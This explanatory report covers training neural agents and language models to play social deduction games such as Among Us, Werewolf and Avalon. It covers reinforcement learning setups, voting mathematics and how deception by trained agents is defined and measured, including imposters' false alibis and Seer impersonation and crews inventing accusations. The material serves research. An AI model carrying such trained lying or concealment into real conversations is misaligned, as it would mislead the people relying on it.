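# Training neural agents in social deduction games: imposters who lie against a crew who vote

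## What is a hidden-role game, and how are its two sides trained?

A hidden-role game, or social deduction game, is a game in which every player secretly belongs to one of two teams. Members of the smaller team know which team each player is on, while members of the larger team know only their own role and have to work out who is working against them from what the others do and say. The best-known example is Mafia, which Dmitry Davidoff created in 1986. Werewolf is the same game with a different story. In the video game Among Us (2018), which is set on a spaceship, players can walk around and see what others do as well as talk.

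Researchers train neural networks on these games because the rules determine who wins, and winning requires inference, persuasion and often lying. The informed players are called werewolves, mafiosi, spies or the evil side, depending on the game. This report calls them all "imposters" and their opponents "crew".

### One round with five players

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified version of Among Us, with four crew members and one imposter on a small grid of rooms. Each crew member has a few tasks in particular rooms and completes each one by staying in its room for a set time. While working, a crew member can't observe its surroundings, so it can miss a killing one step away. The imposter has no tasks. It can move, wait, or kill a crew member in the same room, but after each killing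 a cooldown must pass before it can kill again. Waiting looks exactly like working to other players, so the imposter can easily pass as a crew member doing a task.

Suppose Red is the imposter and kills Blue in a corner room. Yellow walks in and reports the body, and the game moves everyone to a central room to talk. The players, including Red, speak in a random order, two turns each, about a sentence at a time. Yellow may have passed Red in the doorway, while Green may have been busy with a task and seen nothing useful. Then they all vote, and the player with the most votes leaves the game. If there is a tie, nobody leaves.

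The crew wins by finishing all the tasks or by ejecting the imposter. The imposter wins once the living crew no longer outnumber it. In a game that starts with four crew members and one imposter, this happens when three crew members have been killed or mistakenly ejected. Blue's death leaves three crew members. If the players vote to eject Green at the meeting, two remain, and one more killing leaves a single crew member against the imposter.

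Other hidden-role games have different rules. Werewolf has no rooms. The imposters choose a victim at night, and the players argue and vote during the day. Mafia works the same way, so its players have no witnessed events on which to base accusations, as Sarkar and colleagues point out, whereas in Among Us somebody may have seen the killing. Many versions of Werewolf add a Seer, a crew member who learns each night whether one chosen player is a werewolf. Imposters often impersonate the Seer. In Avalon, the players propose and approve teams for missions. Imposters who lose the missions can still win the game if one of them, the Assassin, identifies Merlin, the crew member who knows who they are.

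In all these games, one team has more players and the other has more information, as *Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) points out. Four crew members who agree can outvote one imposter, so the imposter survives only while the crew's votes are split or fall on the wrong person. The crew have to pool what each of them saw, but the imposter takes part in the same conversation. A designer can help the imposter by shortening the cooldown, or help the crew by lightening their workload.

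### Observations, actions and rewards

An *observation* is whatever the game shows one player at one moment. In the five-player game, it is a line of text giving the time, the room, the other players in it and anyone leaving. An *action* is a move the rules allow at that moment or, during a discussion, a message. The *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid \tau)$, gives the probability that a player takes action $a$ after the history $\tau$, which is everything the player has seen and done so far. Here the policy is a neural network, and training changes the numbers inside it. A small network may receive an image of the player's surroundings and output a score for each legal move. For a language model, both the history and the action are text.

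No player sees the whole game, which is called *partial observability*. Yellow's best vote depends on where Red was ten steps ago, but Yellow may have been elsewhere. Yellow's policy must therefore rely on memory and on a *belief*, the probability it assigns to each other player being the imposter. Before seeing any evidence, Yellow should assign each of the other four players a probability of one quarter. After seeing Red walk away from the body, Yellow should raise Red's probability and lower the others.

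The *reward* is the number that training tries to increase. In the simplest case, every member of the winning team gets +1 and every member of the losing team gets −1. Researchers call such a game zero-sum, because one team's gain is the other's loss. This is a *terminal reward*, given once, when the game ends. It is an indisputable measure of success, but it gives little information about which actions helped. A crew member who votes correctly may still lose because the others did not. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) also warn in *One Model, All Roles* that a poor message can be rewarded just because its sender's team won.

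An *intermediate reward* is given during the game for steps that the designer thinks are useful. Kopparapu and colleagues gave ±4 for the result, plus 0.25 to a crew member for picking up a fuel cell and 1 to the imposter for disabling another player. Such rewards speed up learning, but they also build some of the designer's idea of good play into the training, which matters a good deal when the behaviour in question is lying.

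*Reinforcement learning* is the procedure that links reward to policy. The current policy plays a batch of games, and the algorithm then makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Alongside the policy it trains a critic, a network that estimates how much reward to expect from a given situation. The gap between what followed an action and what the critic expected is the action's *advantage*, $A$. PPO adjusts the policy to increase

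$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\big]$$

where $r$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip keeps each update small. Take $\epsilon = 0.2$, and suppose that Red accused Green with a probability of 10% and that it worked out well. The formula favours raising that probability to 12%, and offers nothing for going further until Red has played new games.

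Some work on language models uses a related method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic. The agent plays from the same starting position several times, and GRPO compares each result with the group's average. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, played every starting deal eight times. Researchers also commonly penalise the language model for drifting too far from the original model, so that its messages remain English.

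### Who learns and who stays fixed

In the simplest arrangement, one side learns while the other never changes. *RLupus* (Brandizzi, Grossi and Iocchi, 2021) trained a Werewolf crew with PPO against werewolves that followed a short script. Any rise in the crew's win rate then comes from the crew's learning, but the crew may learn the script's weaknesses and little else. With nine players and a one-bit signal for communication, the trained crew won 40% of games against werewolves scripted to vote for anyone who had voted against a werewolf, and 8% against werewolves that always voted together.

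A frozen network can replace the script. In their comparison across several games, *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had one learner play in different roles with language models that did not learn. In work by He and colleagues, the learner's teammates were frozen copies of its starting version, and a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, played the opposing team.

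In a second arrangement, both sides learn, using separate networks. Kopparapu and colleagues trained five networks together in the same games, one always the imposter and four always crew. Sarkar and colleagues trained each side against earlier versions of the other. Researchers also have to decide whether teammates should share a network. *AgentJet* (2026), which describes a system for training many agents at once, reports a 1.8% improvement from giving each werewolf its own network. It attributes the improvement to werewolves with a shared network talking and voting alike, which an experienced crew can notice. This is plausible, but such a small improvement is weak evidence for it.

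One network can also play every seat. In Jiang and colleagues' system, a single language model receives a different role description for each seat and plays both teams against each other. This form of *self-play* is efficient because every game gives the model experience of both sides, but training can collapse. When He and colleagues tried it, the model's win rate on the games it trained on rose from 57% to 69% within 40 updates, about as fast as under their other arrangements. Near update 90, it collapsed into writing messages that ran to the length limit, and restarting did not help. None of their twelve runs with a single learning seat collapsed. Jiang and colleagues got self-play to work in Werewolf, but only by having another language model screen out bad messages and by stopping early, so the method looks workable but fragile.

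Much of the difficulty in training comes from all the agents learning at once. Reinforcement learning estimates how good an action is from its past results, which assumes that the action will keep having much the same effect. Suppose Red learns that accusing somebody first wins games. As Red starts to accuse early, the crew learns to distrust early accusers, and the tactic begins to hurt Red. Brandizzi and colleagues kept their werewolves scripted partly for this reason. The two policies can also keep countering each other in a cycle, or one can become so much stronger that the other rarely wins and has little to learn from.

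Sarkar and colleagues found that crew members who learned together sometimes settled on a private code, such as keeping silent and voting out whoever spoke. This wins nearly every game until the imposter learns to keep quiet too. To address the problem, they froze one crew member's weights so that it could not learn the code.

### Deception and emergence

In everyday use, deceiving somebody means intending to mislead them. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) formalizes this by requiring that the deceiver intentionally cause the other's decision, and that the other hold a false belief the deceiver does not share. In the survey *AI Deception* (2025), Chen, Fang and colleagues leave intention out. They call a signal deceptive if it gives the receiver a false belief, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits the sender. This suits networks,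 whose intentions nobody can observe directly. The formal version still requires the sender to have a belief, because it compares the receiver's belief with the sender's.

A more practical definition for players shaped by training is that deception is behaviour that makes another player's belief less accurate and that training selected because it does so. Suppose Red is the imposter, and Red's false alibi lowers the crew's estimate of that from 60% to 30%. If such alibis win games because they mislead the crew, and training makes them more common as a result, they are deception. A crew member who misremembers a room and confuses everyone is mistaken rather than deceptive, and so is a language model that invents a detail to no advantage (a hallucination). It is hard to show why training favoured a behaviour, since false alibis might also become more common because the model has learned to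 copy the phrasing of the previous speaker.

Misleading talk comes in several forms, and Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrate three of them with lines from Among Us:

- *False statement* (their word is falsification): "I was in Medbay the whole time", from a player who was in Electrical.
- *Concealment*, which leaves out something relevant: "I finished my tasks quickly", with no mention of the killing nearby.
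- *Equivocation*, which misleads by vagueness: "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened."

The boundaries are less firm than the list suggests. If the last speaker did the killing, "I didn't really see what happened" is false. In the strict sense, a lie must be a false statement that the speaker believes to be untrue, and *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) says that nobody can lie by omission. The distinction matters in practice because a researcher who checks players' claims against the game's log will catch a false alibi but miss a deliberate omission.

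False statements don't always mislead players about who the imposter is. Sarkar and colleagues saw crew members make up evidence to get the real imposter ejected, which gave the others a more accurate belief about who it was. Players can also deceive without speaking, for instance by standing where a task would be.

Behaviour is *emergent* if neither the reward nor the training examples specified it. Misleading the crew is therefore not emergent in an imposter that earns a reward for each crew member it misleads. It may be emergent in an imposter rewarded only for winning, depending on the examples it learned from. Jiang and colleagues rewarded winning, and they describe their werewolves' hiding of identity, for instance by posing as the Seer, as emergent. They found it in 59% of cases among werewolves that survived to the end and 35% among those eliminated earlier. Before the reinforcement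 learning began, however, they had trained the model on games played by human experts, and posing as the Seer is a stock move among human players. Their figures also compare surviving werewolves with eliminated ones, not the model before reinforcement learning with the model after. Hiding was therefore associated with survival, but we can't tell from these figures where the werewolves learned it.

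The same doubt applies to any language model, even one that has never trained on a game. Its original training text includes rules, strategy advice and stories about Mafia, Werewolf and Among Us, and Chen and colleagues list imitating such data as one source of deceptive tendencies. A small network that starts from random weights has no such text to imitate. If it learns to wait for witnesses to leave while standing beside a task it cannot do, that behavior can only have come from the game and its rewards.

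## What does theory say about who should win, and when talking helps?

A crew that wins half its games may be playing well or badly, depending on how often it would win by guessing. For simple games, you can work out that rate by hand.

### What an accurate vote is worth

Take four crew members and one imposter, and leave out the tasks, so that the crew can win only by voting. The game opens with a vote, and after each vote that misses, the imposter kills one crew member. If each vote picks a player at random, the first finds the imposter with a probability of 1/5. After a miss and a killing, two crew members and the imposter remain, and the next vote succeeds with a probability of 1/3. Another miss leaves one crew member against the imposter, who wins. The crew's chance of winning is therefore

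$$\frac{1}{5}+\frac{4}{5}\cdot\frac{1}{3}=\frac{7}{15}\approx 47\%.$$

Suppose that discussion lets the crew find the imposter with probability $a$ at each vote. The crew loses only if both votes miss, so it wins with probability $1-(1-a)^2$. With $a=0.5$, that is 75%. Random voting wins about 47% of games, the same as a steady accuracy of about 27%. Near that level, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds about one and a half points to the win rate, and a crew that improves to 40% accuracy wins 64% of its games. Small improvements in how well the crew reads a conversation, or how well the imposter misleads it, can therefore change the win rate substantially. The formula treats the two votes as independent, but in real games an imposter who has fooled the crew once may well do it again, and can kill whoever suspected it.

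The rules matter as much as the players' skill. *A mathematical model of the Mafia game* (Migdał, 2010) derives the exact odds under random voting. A single imposter among $n$ players wins with probability $(n-1)!!/n!!$, where $n!!$ multiplies every second number from $n$ down. For five players this gives $(4\cdot 2)/(5\cdot 3\cdot 1)=8/15$, the imposter's share in the example above. The imposter wins 37.5% of games with four players and 40.6% with five more crew members. Adding crew can help the imposter because going from an even number of players to the next odd number adds no extra vote and makes each vote more likely to miss.

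When one crew member and one imposter remain, Migdał settles the vote with a coin toss, while in Sarkar and colleagues' game the imposter wins. Their rule cuts a four-player crew's chance of winning by random voting from 5/8 to 1/4. Win rates from different versions of the game are therefore hard to compare without first calculating how often a randomly voting crew would win in each.

### How many imposters make the game even

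In *Mafia*, Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) asked how large the informed team must be for both sides to have a reasonable chance. In their model, $M$ of the $R$ players are imposters. Each round, the players talk, vote somebody out and learn that player's team, and then the imposters kill a crew member.

If nobody has special powers, the crew's best strategy is to vote at random. To make sure the choice is random, all the players announce a number at the same moment. They add up the numbers, divide the total by the number of players, and use the remainder to pick somebody. The result is random if even one crew member picks their number at random. The crew then all vote for the chosen player, and as long as they are the majority, the imposters' votes make no difference.

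No crew strategy can improve on this, because each imposter can copy whatever the crew members do. The two groups then look the same, so the vote is no better than a random draw. The imposters keep copying the crew until they have a majority, and then they control the votes.

Under this kind of play, the game is even when the number of imposters is roughly proportional to the square root of the number of players. In simulations by Braverman and colleagues, the balance point was about $0.643\sqrt{R}$, or 6 imposters among 100 players and 64 among 10,000. Their proof follows the quantity

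$$X=\frac{M(M-1)}{R},$$

which on average stays the same from one round to the next (a *martingale*). With five players and two imposters, for instance, $X=0.4$. The vote removes an imposter with probability 2/5, and then $X=0$. Otherwise two imposters remain among three players after the killing, and $X=2/3$. The average is $\frac{3}{5}\cdot\frac{2}{3}=0.4$, as before.

Because $X$ holds steady, $M$ shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of $R$. If 100 of 10,000 players are imposters, about 10 imposters will be left when 100 players remain, which raises their share from 1% to 10%. They reach half of the survivors only when about four players are left, so a few votes decide the game. If the game starts with 1,000 imposters instead, they reach half when about 400 players remain, and the crew has almost no chance. If it starts with 10, the last imposter has to survive about 50 votes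 alone to win.

Braverman and colleagues suspected that the square root appears because the crew acts in only half of the rounds, while the imposters act in all of them. If the crew acted in a fraction $\alpha$ of the rounds, the balance point would be about $R^\alpha$. *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (2008) proves their conjecture.

The result changes if the game has a single detective, Mafia's version of the Seer, who checks one player each night. Braverman and colleagues proved that the imposters then need a fixed fraction of all the players to have a real chance, however large the game is.

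The detective helps the crew more by confirming who is crew than by finding imposters. Finding imposters would not be enough, because even a detective who survives for a typical length of time can check only about half of the imposters, and in a large game the other half can still be far more than $\sqrt{R}$. Instead, the detective checks players at random for a set number of rounds, privately sends a list of the confirmed crew members to everyone on it, and then asks to be voted out. The ejection shows that the detective was genuine, so the people on the list can trust one another. Each day they secretly agree on a random player outside the list, and the crew votes that player out. An imposter gains nothing by posing as the detective, because the crew votes out everyone who claims the role.

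For example, with 10,000 players and 100 imposters, the imposters have the advantage if there is no detective. If there is a detective, the plan is for the detective to check players for 1,000 rounds. According to Braverman and colleagues' bounds, the detective has at least an 80% chance of surviving that long, and the list then holds, on average, at least about 700 living crew members, against at most 100 imposters.

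The plan requires private messages and secret ballots. Without them, the detective can wait until the list covers more than half of the living players and then read it out in public. But the detective must then survive until most of the players are gone, and the guarantee is much weaker. Even a small group of imposters has some chance of winning by killing the detective first.

### When a message carries information

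In the game without a detective, discussion is useless to ideal players. Suppose Red says "I was in Electrical". Green should multiply the odds that Red is the imposter by

$$\frac{P(\text{Red says this}\mid\text{Red is the imposter})}{P(\text{Red says this}\mid\text{Red is crew})}.$$

If Red would make a statement equally often as an imposter or a crew member, the likelihood ratio is 1 and Green learns nothing from it. When the crew have no private evidence, an imposter can always speak as a crew member would because, as Migdał points out, it knows more than any of them. He adds that the argument fails if something else gives the imposter away, such as blushing when accused.

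Theory thus predicts that the imposter's basic strategy is to imitate the crew. The imposter should say and do what a crew member in its place would, and lie only when the truth would distinguish it from the crew.

Near the end of the game, imitating the crew may no longer be the imposters' best strategy. *Optimal Strategy in Werewolf Game* (Wang, 2024) considers a vote between two imposters and two crew members, in a version where equal numbers do not end the game. If the random draw picks a crew member, the imposters go along with it and win. If it picks an imposter, they break cover and both vote for the same crew member, forcing a tie that is settled at random. With five players left and a killing about to happen, this tactic raises the imposters' chance of winning from 3/4 to 7/8, but it does not help a lone imposter.

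Talking helps the crew when one of them has seen a kill. Suppose that in the five-player game, Yellow saw Red kill a sixth player before the first vote. Yellow accuses Red, and Red's best reply is to accuse Yellow. A falsely accused crew member would do the same, since only an imposter would have invented the charge. The other three can't tell who is lying, but they know that one of the two is the imposter. They vote out one and, if the game continues, the other. The crew now wins every time instead of 47% of the time. If only one vote were left, the same testimony would give them an even chance.

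All of this depends on crew members never making up accusations. The crews that Sarkar and colleagues trained did make them up, and in a group like that, two players who accuse each other may both be crew.

In Wang's simulations of games of ordinary size, a detective raises the crew's chance of winning. With four ordinary crew members, a detective and one imposter, the crew wins 70% of games if the detective reports on the first day. If the detective has no special power, the first night's killing leaves the five-player game from the earlier example, and the crew wins 47%. With seven ordinary crew members, a detective and two imposters, the crew wins 53%, compared with 30% if the detective is an ordinary crew member. But Wang forbids anyone else to claim to be the detective, which is a standard lie in Werewolf. The gain would presumably be smaller if imposters could tell that lie.

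Even reliable evidence helps only if it changes votes. Wang notes that everybody ignoring the detective's report is one *equilibrium*, a situation in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. A single player who believed the report could rarely change the result of the vote.

*Learning to Discuss Strategically* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar equilibrium in a three-player version of One Night Ultimate Werewolf. Two players are werewolves, and the third, the Robber, may secretly swap cards with one of them before a single vote. A win scores +1 and a loss −1. Without discussion, the player who began as the Robber always wins, and this remains an equilibrium if the players talk but ignore what they hear. If talk does affect the werewolves' beliefs, the Robber's expected score depends only on the probability they assign to the Robber not having swapped. By the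 paper's formula, the score is −1 when that probability is 1/4, +0.25 when it is 1/3, and +1 when it is 1/2, so a Robber who could choose the werewolves' beliefs would choose 1/2. But the calculation takes those beliefs as given and does not explain why werewolves who know what the Robber wants would believe anything it said.

### Ideal play for a team that doesn't know its members

For messages to mean something, the crew must agree in advance on how to use them, and the imposters will know of the agreement because they are sitting at the same table. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden-Role Games*, built a definition of ideal play around this problem. In a *hidden-role equilibrium*, the crew first chooses a strategy $x$ for every player who turns out to be crew, including how to talk. The imposters know $x$ and choose the reply $y$ that hurts the crew most. If $u(x,y)$ is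 the crew's expected result, the value of the game is

$$v=\max_x\,\min_y\,u(x,y).$$

The order in which the two sides choose their strategies matters. If the imposters had to choose first, the crew could pick a long random password and all say it at the start, and anyone who didn't know it would be exposed as an imposter. The code of silence that Sarkar and colleagues' crews settled on worked in much the same way until the imposter learned it. Carminati and colleagues also reject the Nash equilibrium, because a crew can be stuck with a poor convention that no member can improve alone.

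One of their examples shows how little private information the crew may need. Three players receive cards, two marked "crew" and one marked "imposter". After talking, they elect one player, and that player's team wins. The imposter claims to be crew, so the crew can do no better than elect someone at random, which wins two times in three. If the crew cards are also marked A and B, everyone announces a letter, and the imposter has to either repeat a crew member's letter or say something no crew member would. The crew then elects a player who announced A or B and whose letter nobody else announced, so it always wins. Crew members can't tell from their own letters who the imposter is, but each knows something about the other's card, and the imposter doesn't know which letter is safe to claim.

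To compute equilibria for larger games, Carminati and colleagues assume that any two players can exchange private messages, and that the imposters are a minority and act as one player. Under these conditions, cryptographic methods let the players imitate a trusted mediator. Crew members report everything they know to the mediator, which recommends a move to each player. Imposters may lie to it, but only with messages that a truthful crew member might have sent, since any other message would expose them. Standard algorithms can then solve the problem as a two-player game between the mediator and one adversary.

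They used this method to solve Avalon for five and six players, two of them imposters. The crew's chances of winning are as follows.

| Special roles | Five players | Six players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| Merlin | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Merlin and Mordred | 41.0% | 52.5% |
| Merlin and two Mordreds | 27.8% | 29.1% |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival and Morgana | 55.8% | not solved |

Five players can form ten groups of three, only one of which is the crew. With ideal play, the crew effectively gets three attempts at sending that group on a mission, so it wins 3 times in 10, the same as by blind guessing. When Merlin knows both imposters, the crew always completes its missions, and the imposters can win only by picking Merlin out of the three crew members. When one of the imposters is Mordred, whom Merlin can't see, the crew completes its missions 67% of the time, and the imposters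 then identify Merlin in 39% of those games.

If both imposters are Mordreds, Merlin knows nothing useful, but the crew still wins 27.8% of the time. Blind guessing would give it only 20%, which is a 30% win rate reduced by the one-in-three chance that the imposters pick out Merlin. The crew does better because it can coordinate around whoever holds the only genuine Merlin card, much as it did with the letters. In the equilibrium that Carminati and colleagues work out for this case, the imposters never claim to be Merlin and behave like ordinary crew members, as the argument about imitation predicts.

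Avalon players normally talk in front of everyone. A crew with private channels could always choose not to use them, so these figures are best read as upper bounds for a crew that talks only in public.

### Exploitability

A solved game offers a stricter test of a trained player than its win rate against the opponents it trained with. *Exploitability* measures how much an opponent can gain by learning a player's strategy and choosing the best possible reply. For a crew strategy $x$ it is

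$$v-\min_y\,u(x,y),$$

the difference between what an ideal crew can guarantee and what this one gets against its worst opponent.

Suppose a crew in the five-player game has learned to vote out the quietest player. It will beat an imposter who says little but lose every game to one who always talks more than somebody else, so its exploitability is 7/15, the maximum. A crew that votes by adding up random numbers has an exploitability of zero, but it wins no more than 47% of games even against an imposter who practically confesses. A player can therefore be hard to exploit but bad at punishing mistakes. Carminati and colleagues' faster algorithm brought exploitability below 0.001 in under ten minutes in their largest Avalon game.

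Researchers can't compute the best reply to a large neural network exactly, but they can freeze the network and train a new opponent against it, as they have done to plot exploitability curves for language-model crews. The opponent's gain is only a lower bound on the network's exploitability, because a better opponent might have gained more.

The equilibrium value $v$ is also infeasible to compute for full games with free speech. Even without conversation, five-player Avalon has at least $10^{56}$ distinguishable situations. Carminati and colleagues cut this to about $10^8$ or fewer by proving that many choices don't affect the result, but these simplifications rely on the simulated mediator. DeepRole, an earlier Avalon system, uses neural networks to estimate how positions will turn out, and its players do not talk.

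Speech makes the problem far larger. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{80}$ different twenty-word strings, and a discussion contains many of them. With private channels, the mediator argument shows which messages an exact solution has to consider. For public talk, Carminati and colleagues proved that finding the game's value is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and they leave open whether it can be done in finite time. They also expect the best messages to look more like cryptography than English, so even an exact solution might not help much in judging whether Red's alibi was good.

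## What do networks learn when they start without language?

Players of a hidden-role game don't have to talk. In three studies published between 2019 and 2022, the networks could only make moves, cast votes or send symbols with no agreed meaning, and they had no human text or records of human games to imitate.

### A ship, some fuel and a freezing beam

In Hidden Agenda, which Kopparapu and colleagues based partly on Among Us, four crew members and one imposter move around a ship on a grid of 40 by 31 squares. Crew members collect fuel cells from rooms near the corners, carrying at most two at a time, and have to drop them down a grate in the middle of the ship. The imposter has a beam that reaches two squares ahead and one to either side. Anyone it hits stays frozen for the rest of the game and can't vote.

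The game moves everyone to a voting room when a crew member outside the beam's reach sees the imposter fire it, or when 200 steps have passed since the last vote. Voting lasts 25 steps. At each step, every player sees what the others chose one step earlier, then names somebody or abstains. Only the choices at the last step count. A player named by at least half of the active voters goes to jail. The crew wins by delivering enough fuel or jailing the imposter, and the imposter wins once only one crew member is still active. After 3,000 steps the game is a draw.

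Each player receives a small picture of its surroundings, covering nine squares ahead, five to each side and one behind. It also receives its own fuel count, the crew's progress and everyone's latest votes. The game shuffles the players' colours each time, so the crew can't just learn that one colour is dangerous.

The rewards include ±4 for winning or losing and the small rewards for collecting fuel and freezing crew members. Crew members also gain 0.25 for delivering fuel and lose 1 when the imposter freezes them. Kopparapu and colleagues tried a reward for voting players off while tuning the game, but they don't list it for the finished version. Players get no reward for hiding, staying near a partner or misleading a vote.

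The standard agent is a fairly small network that starts from random weights. One part processes the picture, a second combines the result with the other information, and a third, a recurrent network with 128 units, carries a memory from each step to the next. The agent produces its policy and its critic's estimate from that memory, and the learning algorithm uses them much as PPO does.

Kopparapu and colleagues made two additions to this agent, both of which use the true roles only during training. The first gives the critic every player's role and distance. Suppose that a crew member always gets frozen, and loses 1 point, if it lets the imposter come close. A critic without the roles would predict a loss of 0.25 whenever any of the other four players approached. Whatever the crew member did next would then receive a negative advantage if that player was the imposter and a positive one if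 not. A critic with the roles already predicts the loss of 1 when the imposter approaches, so only an action that changes the outcome, such as getting away, receives a large advantage.

The second addition is role prediction. A small extra network predicts who the imposter is from the agent's memory, and training corrects both the prediction and the memory behind it. The penalty is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the right answer. A probability of 25% gives a penalty of about 1.39, while 90% gives about 0.11. This pushes the agent to remember evidence about roles, but it does not train it to use that evidence. During play, the policy receives neither the true roles nor the corrections.

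### Three ways for training to end

Kopparapu and colleagues trained the extended agent ten times, for a billion steps each. In three runs, the crew ended up winning mostly by voting out the imposter, and in two by delivering the fuel. In the other five, the imposter won by freezing the crew. The researchers then trained the standard agent ten times, and in every run the imposter ended up winning by freezing the crew.

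If the two agents were equally likely to produce a winning crew, all five winning crews would come from the same agent only about 3% of the time. The additions therefore probably helped, but Kopparapu and colleagues made both at once, so we can't tell which one mattered. They had also chosen the rules to bring out as many different strategies as possible, based on one training run for each setting. The ten runs might have divided quite differently with a slower beam or less fuel to deliver.

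They call the three outcomes equilibria, but not Nash equilibria, because one team had become so efficient that the other rarely got far enough to learn a counter-strategy. A crew that loses every game to freezing may have good replies that it never discovers. The outcomes are better understood as points where learning settles, and which one a run reaches depends partly on chance.

In the runs that the crew went on to win, its error in predicting roles fell sharply early in training. By the end, the error was similar in all three kinds of run, which Kopparapu and colleagues attribute to the imposters also improving. So in the runs the imposter won, the crew eventually predicted roles about as well as the winning crews, but still lost. It may have learned to do so too late, when the imposter was already freezing everyone before a vote could matter. Accurate early predictions may also be a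 result of doing well, since a crew that survives longer sees more evidence.

Recognising the imposter and beating it are separate skills. Sarkar and colleagues later used role prediction to train language models, and Zhang and colleagues found that such models learn to infer roles more reliably than they learn to win.

### Partners, ambushes and public votes

The networks first learned basic behaviour. Crew members collected fuel and kept away from other players, and the imposter chased and froze the crew. More elaborate behaviour varied from run to run.

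In a run that the crew won by delivering fuel, the four crew members formed two pairs. Kopparapu and colleagues measured the distances between players over ten games and compared their final votes. Partners stayed close together and usually voted alike. Human players of Among Us use the same "buddy" system, because an imposter who attacks one partner leaves the other as a witness.

The evidence for pairing is weaker than it sounds. The analysis sorts the crew so that the two closest members come first, so some pairing would appear even if everyone moved at random. The matching votes are stronger evidence, but they don't necessarily mean that partners were coordinating, because two players who stand together see the same things and may reach the same conclusion separately.

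Some imposters learned to freeze only isolated crew members. The reward for freezing somebody is the same whether or not anyone is watching, but a witness triggers a vote that can make the imposter lose the game. Waiting until the victim is alone keeps the others from learning who the imposter is. Neither the rewards nor any example specified this simple form of concealment. But isolated victims may also be easier to catch. To check whether this explains the preference, one could retrain the imposter in a version where witnesses can't start a vote. If it still preferred isolated victims, concealment would not be the reason.

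The 25 steps of voting give the players a crude way to communicate. Kopparapu and colleagues describe one game in which the orange imposter stayed close to the pink crew member, fired at it and missed. This started a vote, and the others apparently couldn't tell which of the two had fired. Most of the votes went to orange or pink, and the group jailed pink.

The imposter, orange, then followed green and missed again. This time green voted for orange at almost every step. Orange voted for green at first but then switched to blue, whose own vote was wasted on the jailed pink player. Eventually purple switched its vote to orange. Purple and green then had half of the four active votes, which was enough to jail orange and win.

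Green's steady vote worked as an accusation, and purple seems to have been persuaded by it. Orange first responded by voting for green, its accuser, which is the best reply in the simple model with a witness. But an imposter that doesn't abstain has to vote for a crew member, so a single vote for green is weak evidence of strategy. Kopparapu and colleagues picked this game as an illustration and interpreted it afterwards. To show that votes carry information, they could have replaced one player's early votes with random ones and measured how often the others changed theirs.

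Any meaning the votes had was shared among five networks that had trained only with one another. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) includes the public version of the game in a larger collection of test environments, where trained players are placed among unfamiliar ones. In one test, the crew faces an imposter that attacks at the first opportunity, with little regard for who is watching. In another, an imposter joins a crew that flees when chased but votes badly. The public version's rewards are strictly zero-sum, so they no longer include points for handling fuel.

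### Symbols with no agreed meaning

In RLupus, the Werewolf system built by Brandizzi and colleagues, each player could send a signal that everyone saw. The researchers set the signal's length and the number of different symbols it could contain, but gave the symbols no meaning, so the crew had to develop a code during training if it was to use them. To keep votes from becoming a second means of communication, players lost points for voting for anyone who then survived.

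The smallest game has six villagers and three werewolves. After the first night's killing, eight players are left, and from then on the villagers can't afford a single mistake. They must find a werewolf among eight players, then another among six, then the last among four. If they vote at random, their chance of winning is

$$\frac{3}{8}\cdot\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{4}\approx 3.1\%.$$

The 21-player game leaves more room for error, and random voting wins 11.6% of the time. The table gives the win rates of trained villagers against werewolves that choose a villager at random each time they vote or kill.

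| Signal each player can send | 9 players | 21 players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 42% |
| One bit | 19% | 25% |
| Nine bits | 45% | 98% |
| One symbol, with as many to choose from as there are players | 21% | 72% |
| As many such symbols as there are players | 19% | 61% |

Since the villagers in the nine-player game must vote correctly three times in a row, a 4.4% win rate corresponds to a steady accuracy of about 35% per vote. One bit of communication raises that to 57%, and nine bits raise it to 77%. Villagers who could communicate chose better targets, although the share of players voting for the same target stayed at about 47% in all of the nine-player settings. They also voted for themselves less, which Brandizzi and colleagues partly credit for their success.

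Brandizzi and colleagues left the analysis of what the signals meant for future work, and suggested only that bits might suit a game with two roles. Another possibility is that the villagers invented a password. If they all learned to send the same pattern of nine bits, a werewolf sending a random pattern would match it only once in 512 tries, and everyone would know whom to vote for. With one bit, it would match half the time, which would explain why nine bits work so much better than one.

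A larger set of possible messages does not always help. The villagers did no better with nine symbols of nine options each, which allow about 387 million messages, than with one bit. A code is useful only if everyone learns the same one, which may be harder when there are more possible codes.

When players in the 21-player game could send one bit, the villagers' win rate fell from 42% to 25%. This looks more like a failure of training than an effect of short messages, because the villagers could have ignored the bit and done as well as before. Brandizzi and colleagues think the algorithm explored the larger game poorly and got stuck. In a 16-player game with two werewolves, one bit raised the win rate from 90.2% to 98.4%. The paper reports one figure for each setting, without the variation between runs, so a single unlucky run could also have produced the drop.

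In the larger games, training raised the villagers' win rate even without signals, from 11.6% to 42% with 21 players and from 56.9% to 90.2% with 16. The villagers may have learned from the votes despite the penalty. The scripted werewolves target only villagers, so they never vote for one another. A 21-player game lasts nearly eight days, long enough for this to form a pattern in the public votes. The nine-player game usually ends within two days, and training without signals raised the win rate there by barely a percentage point.

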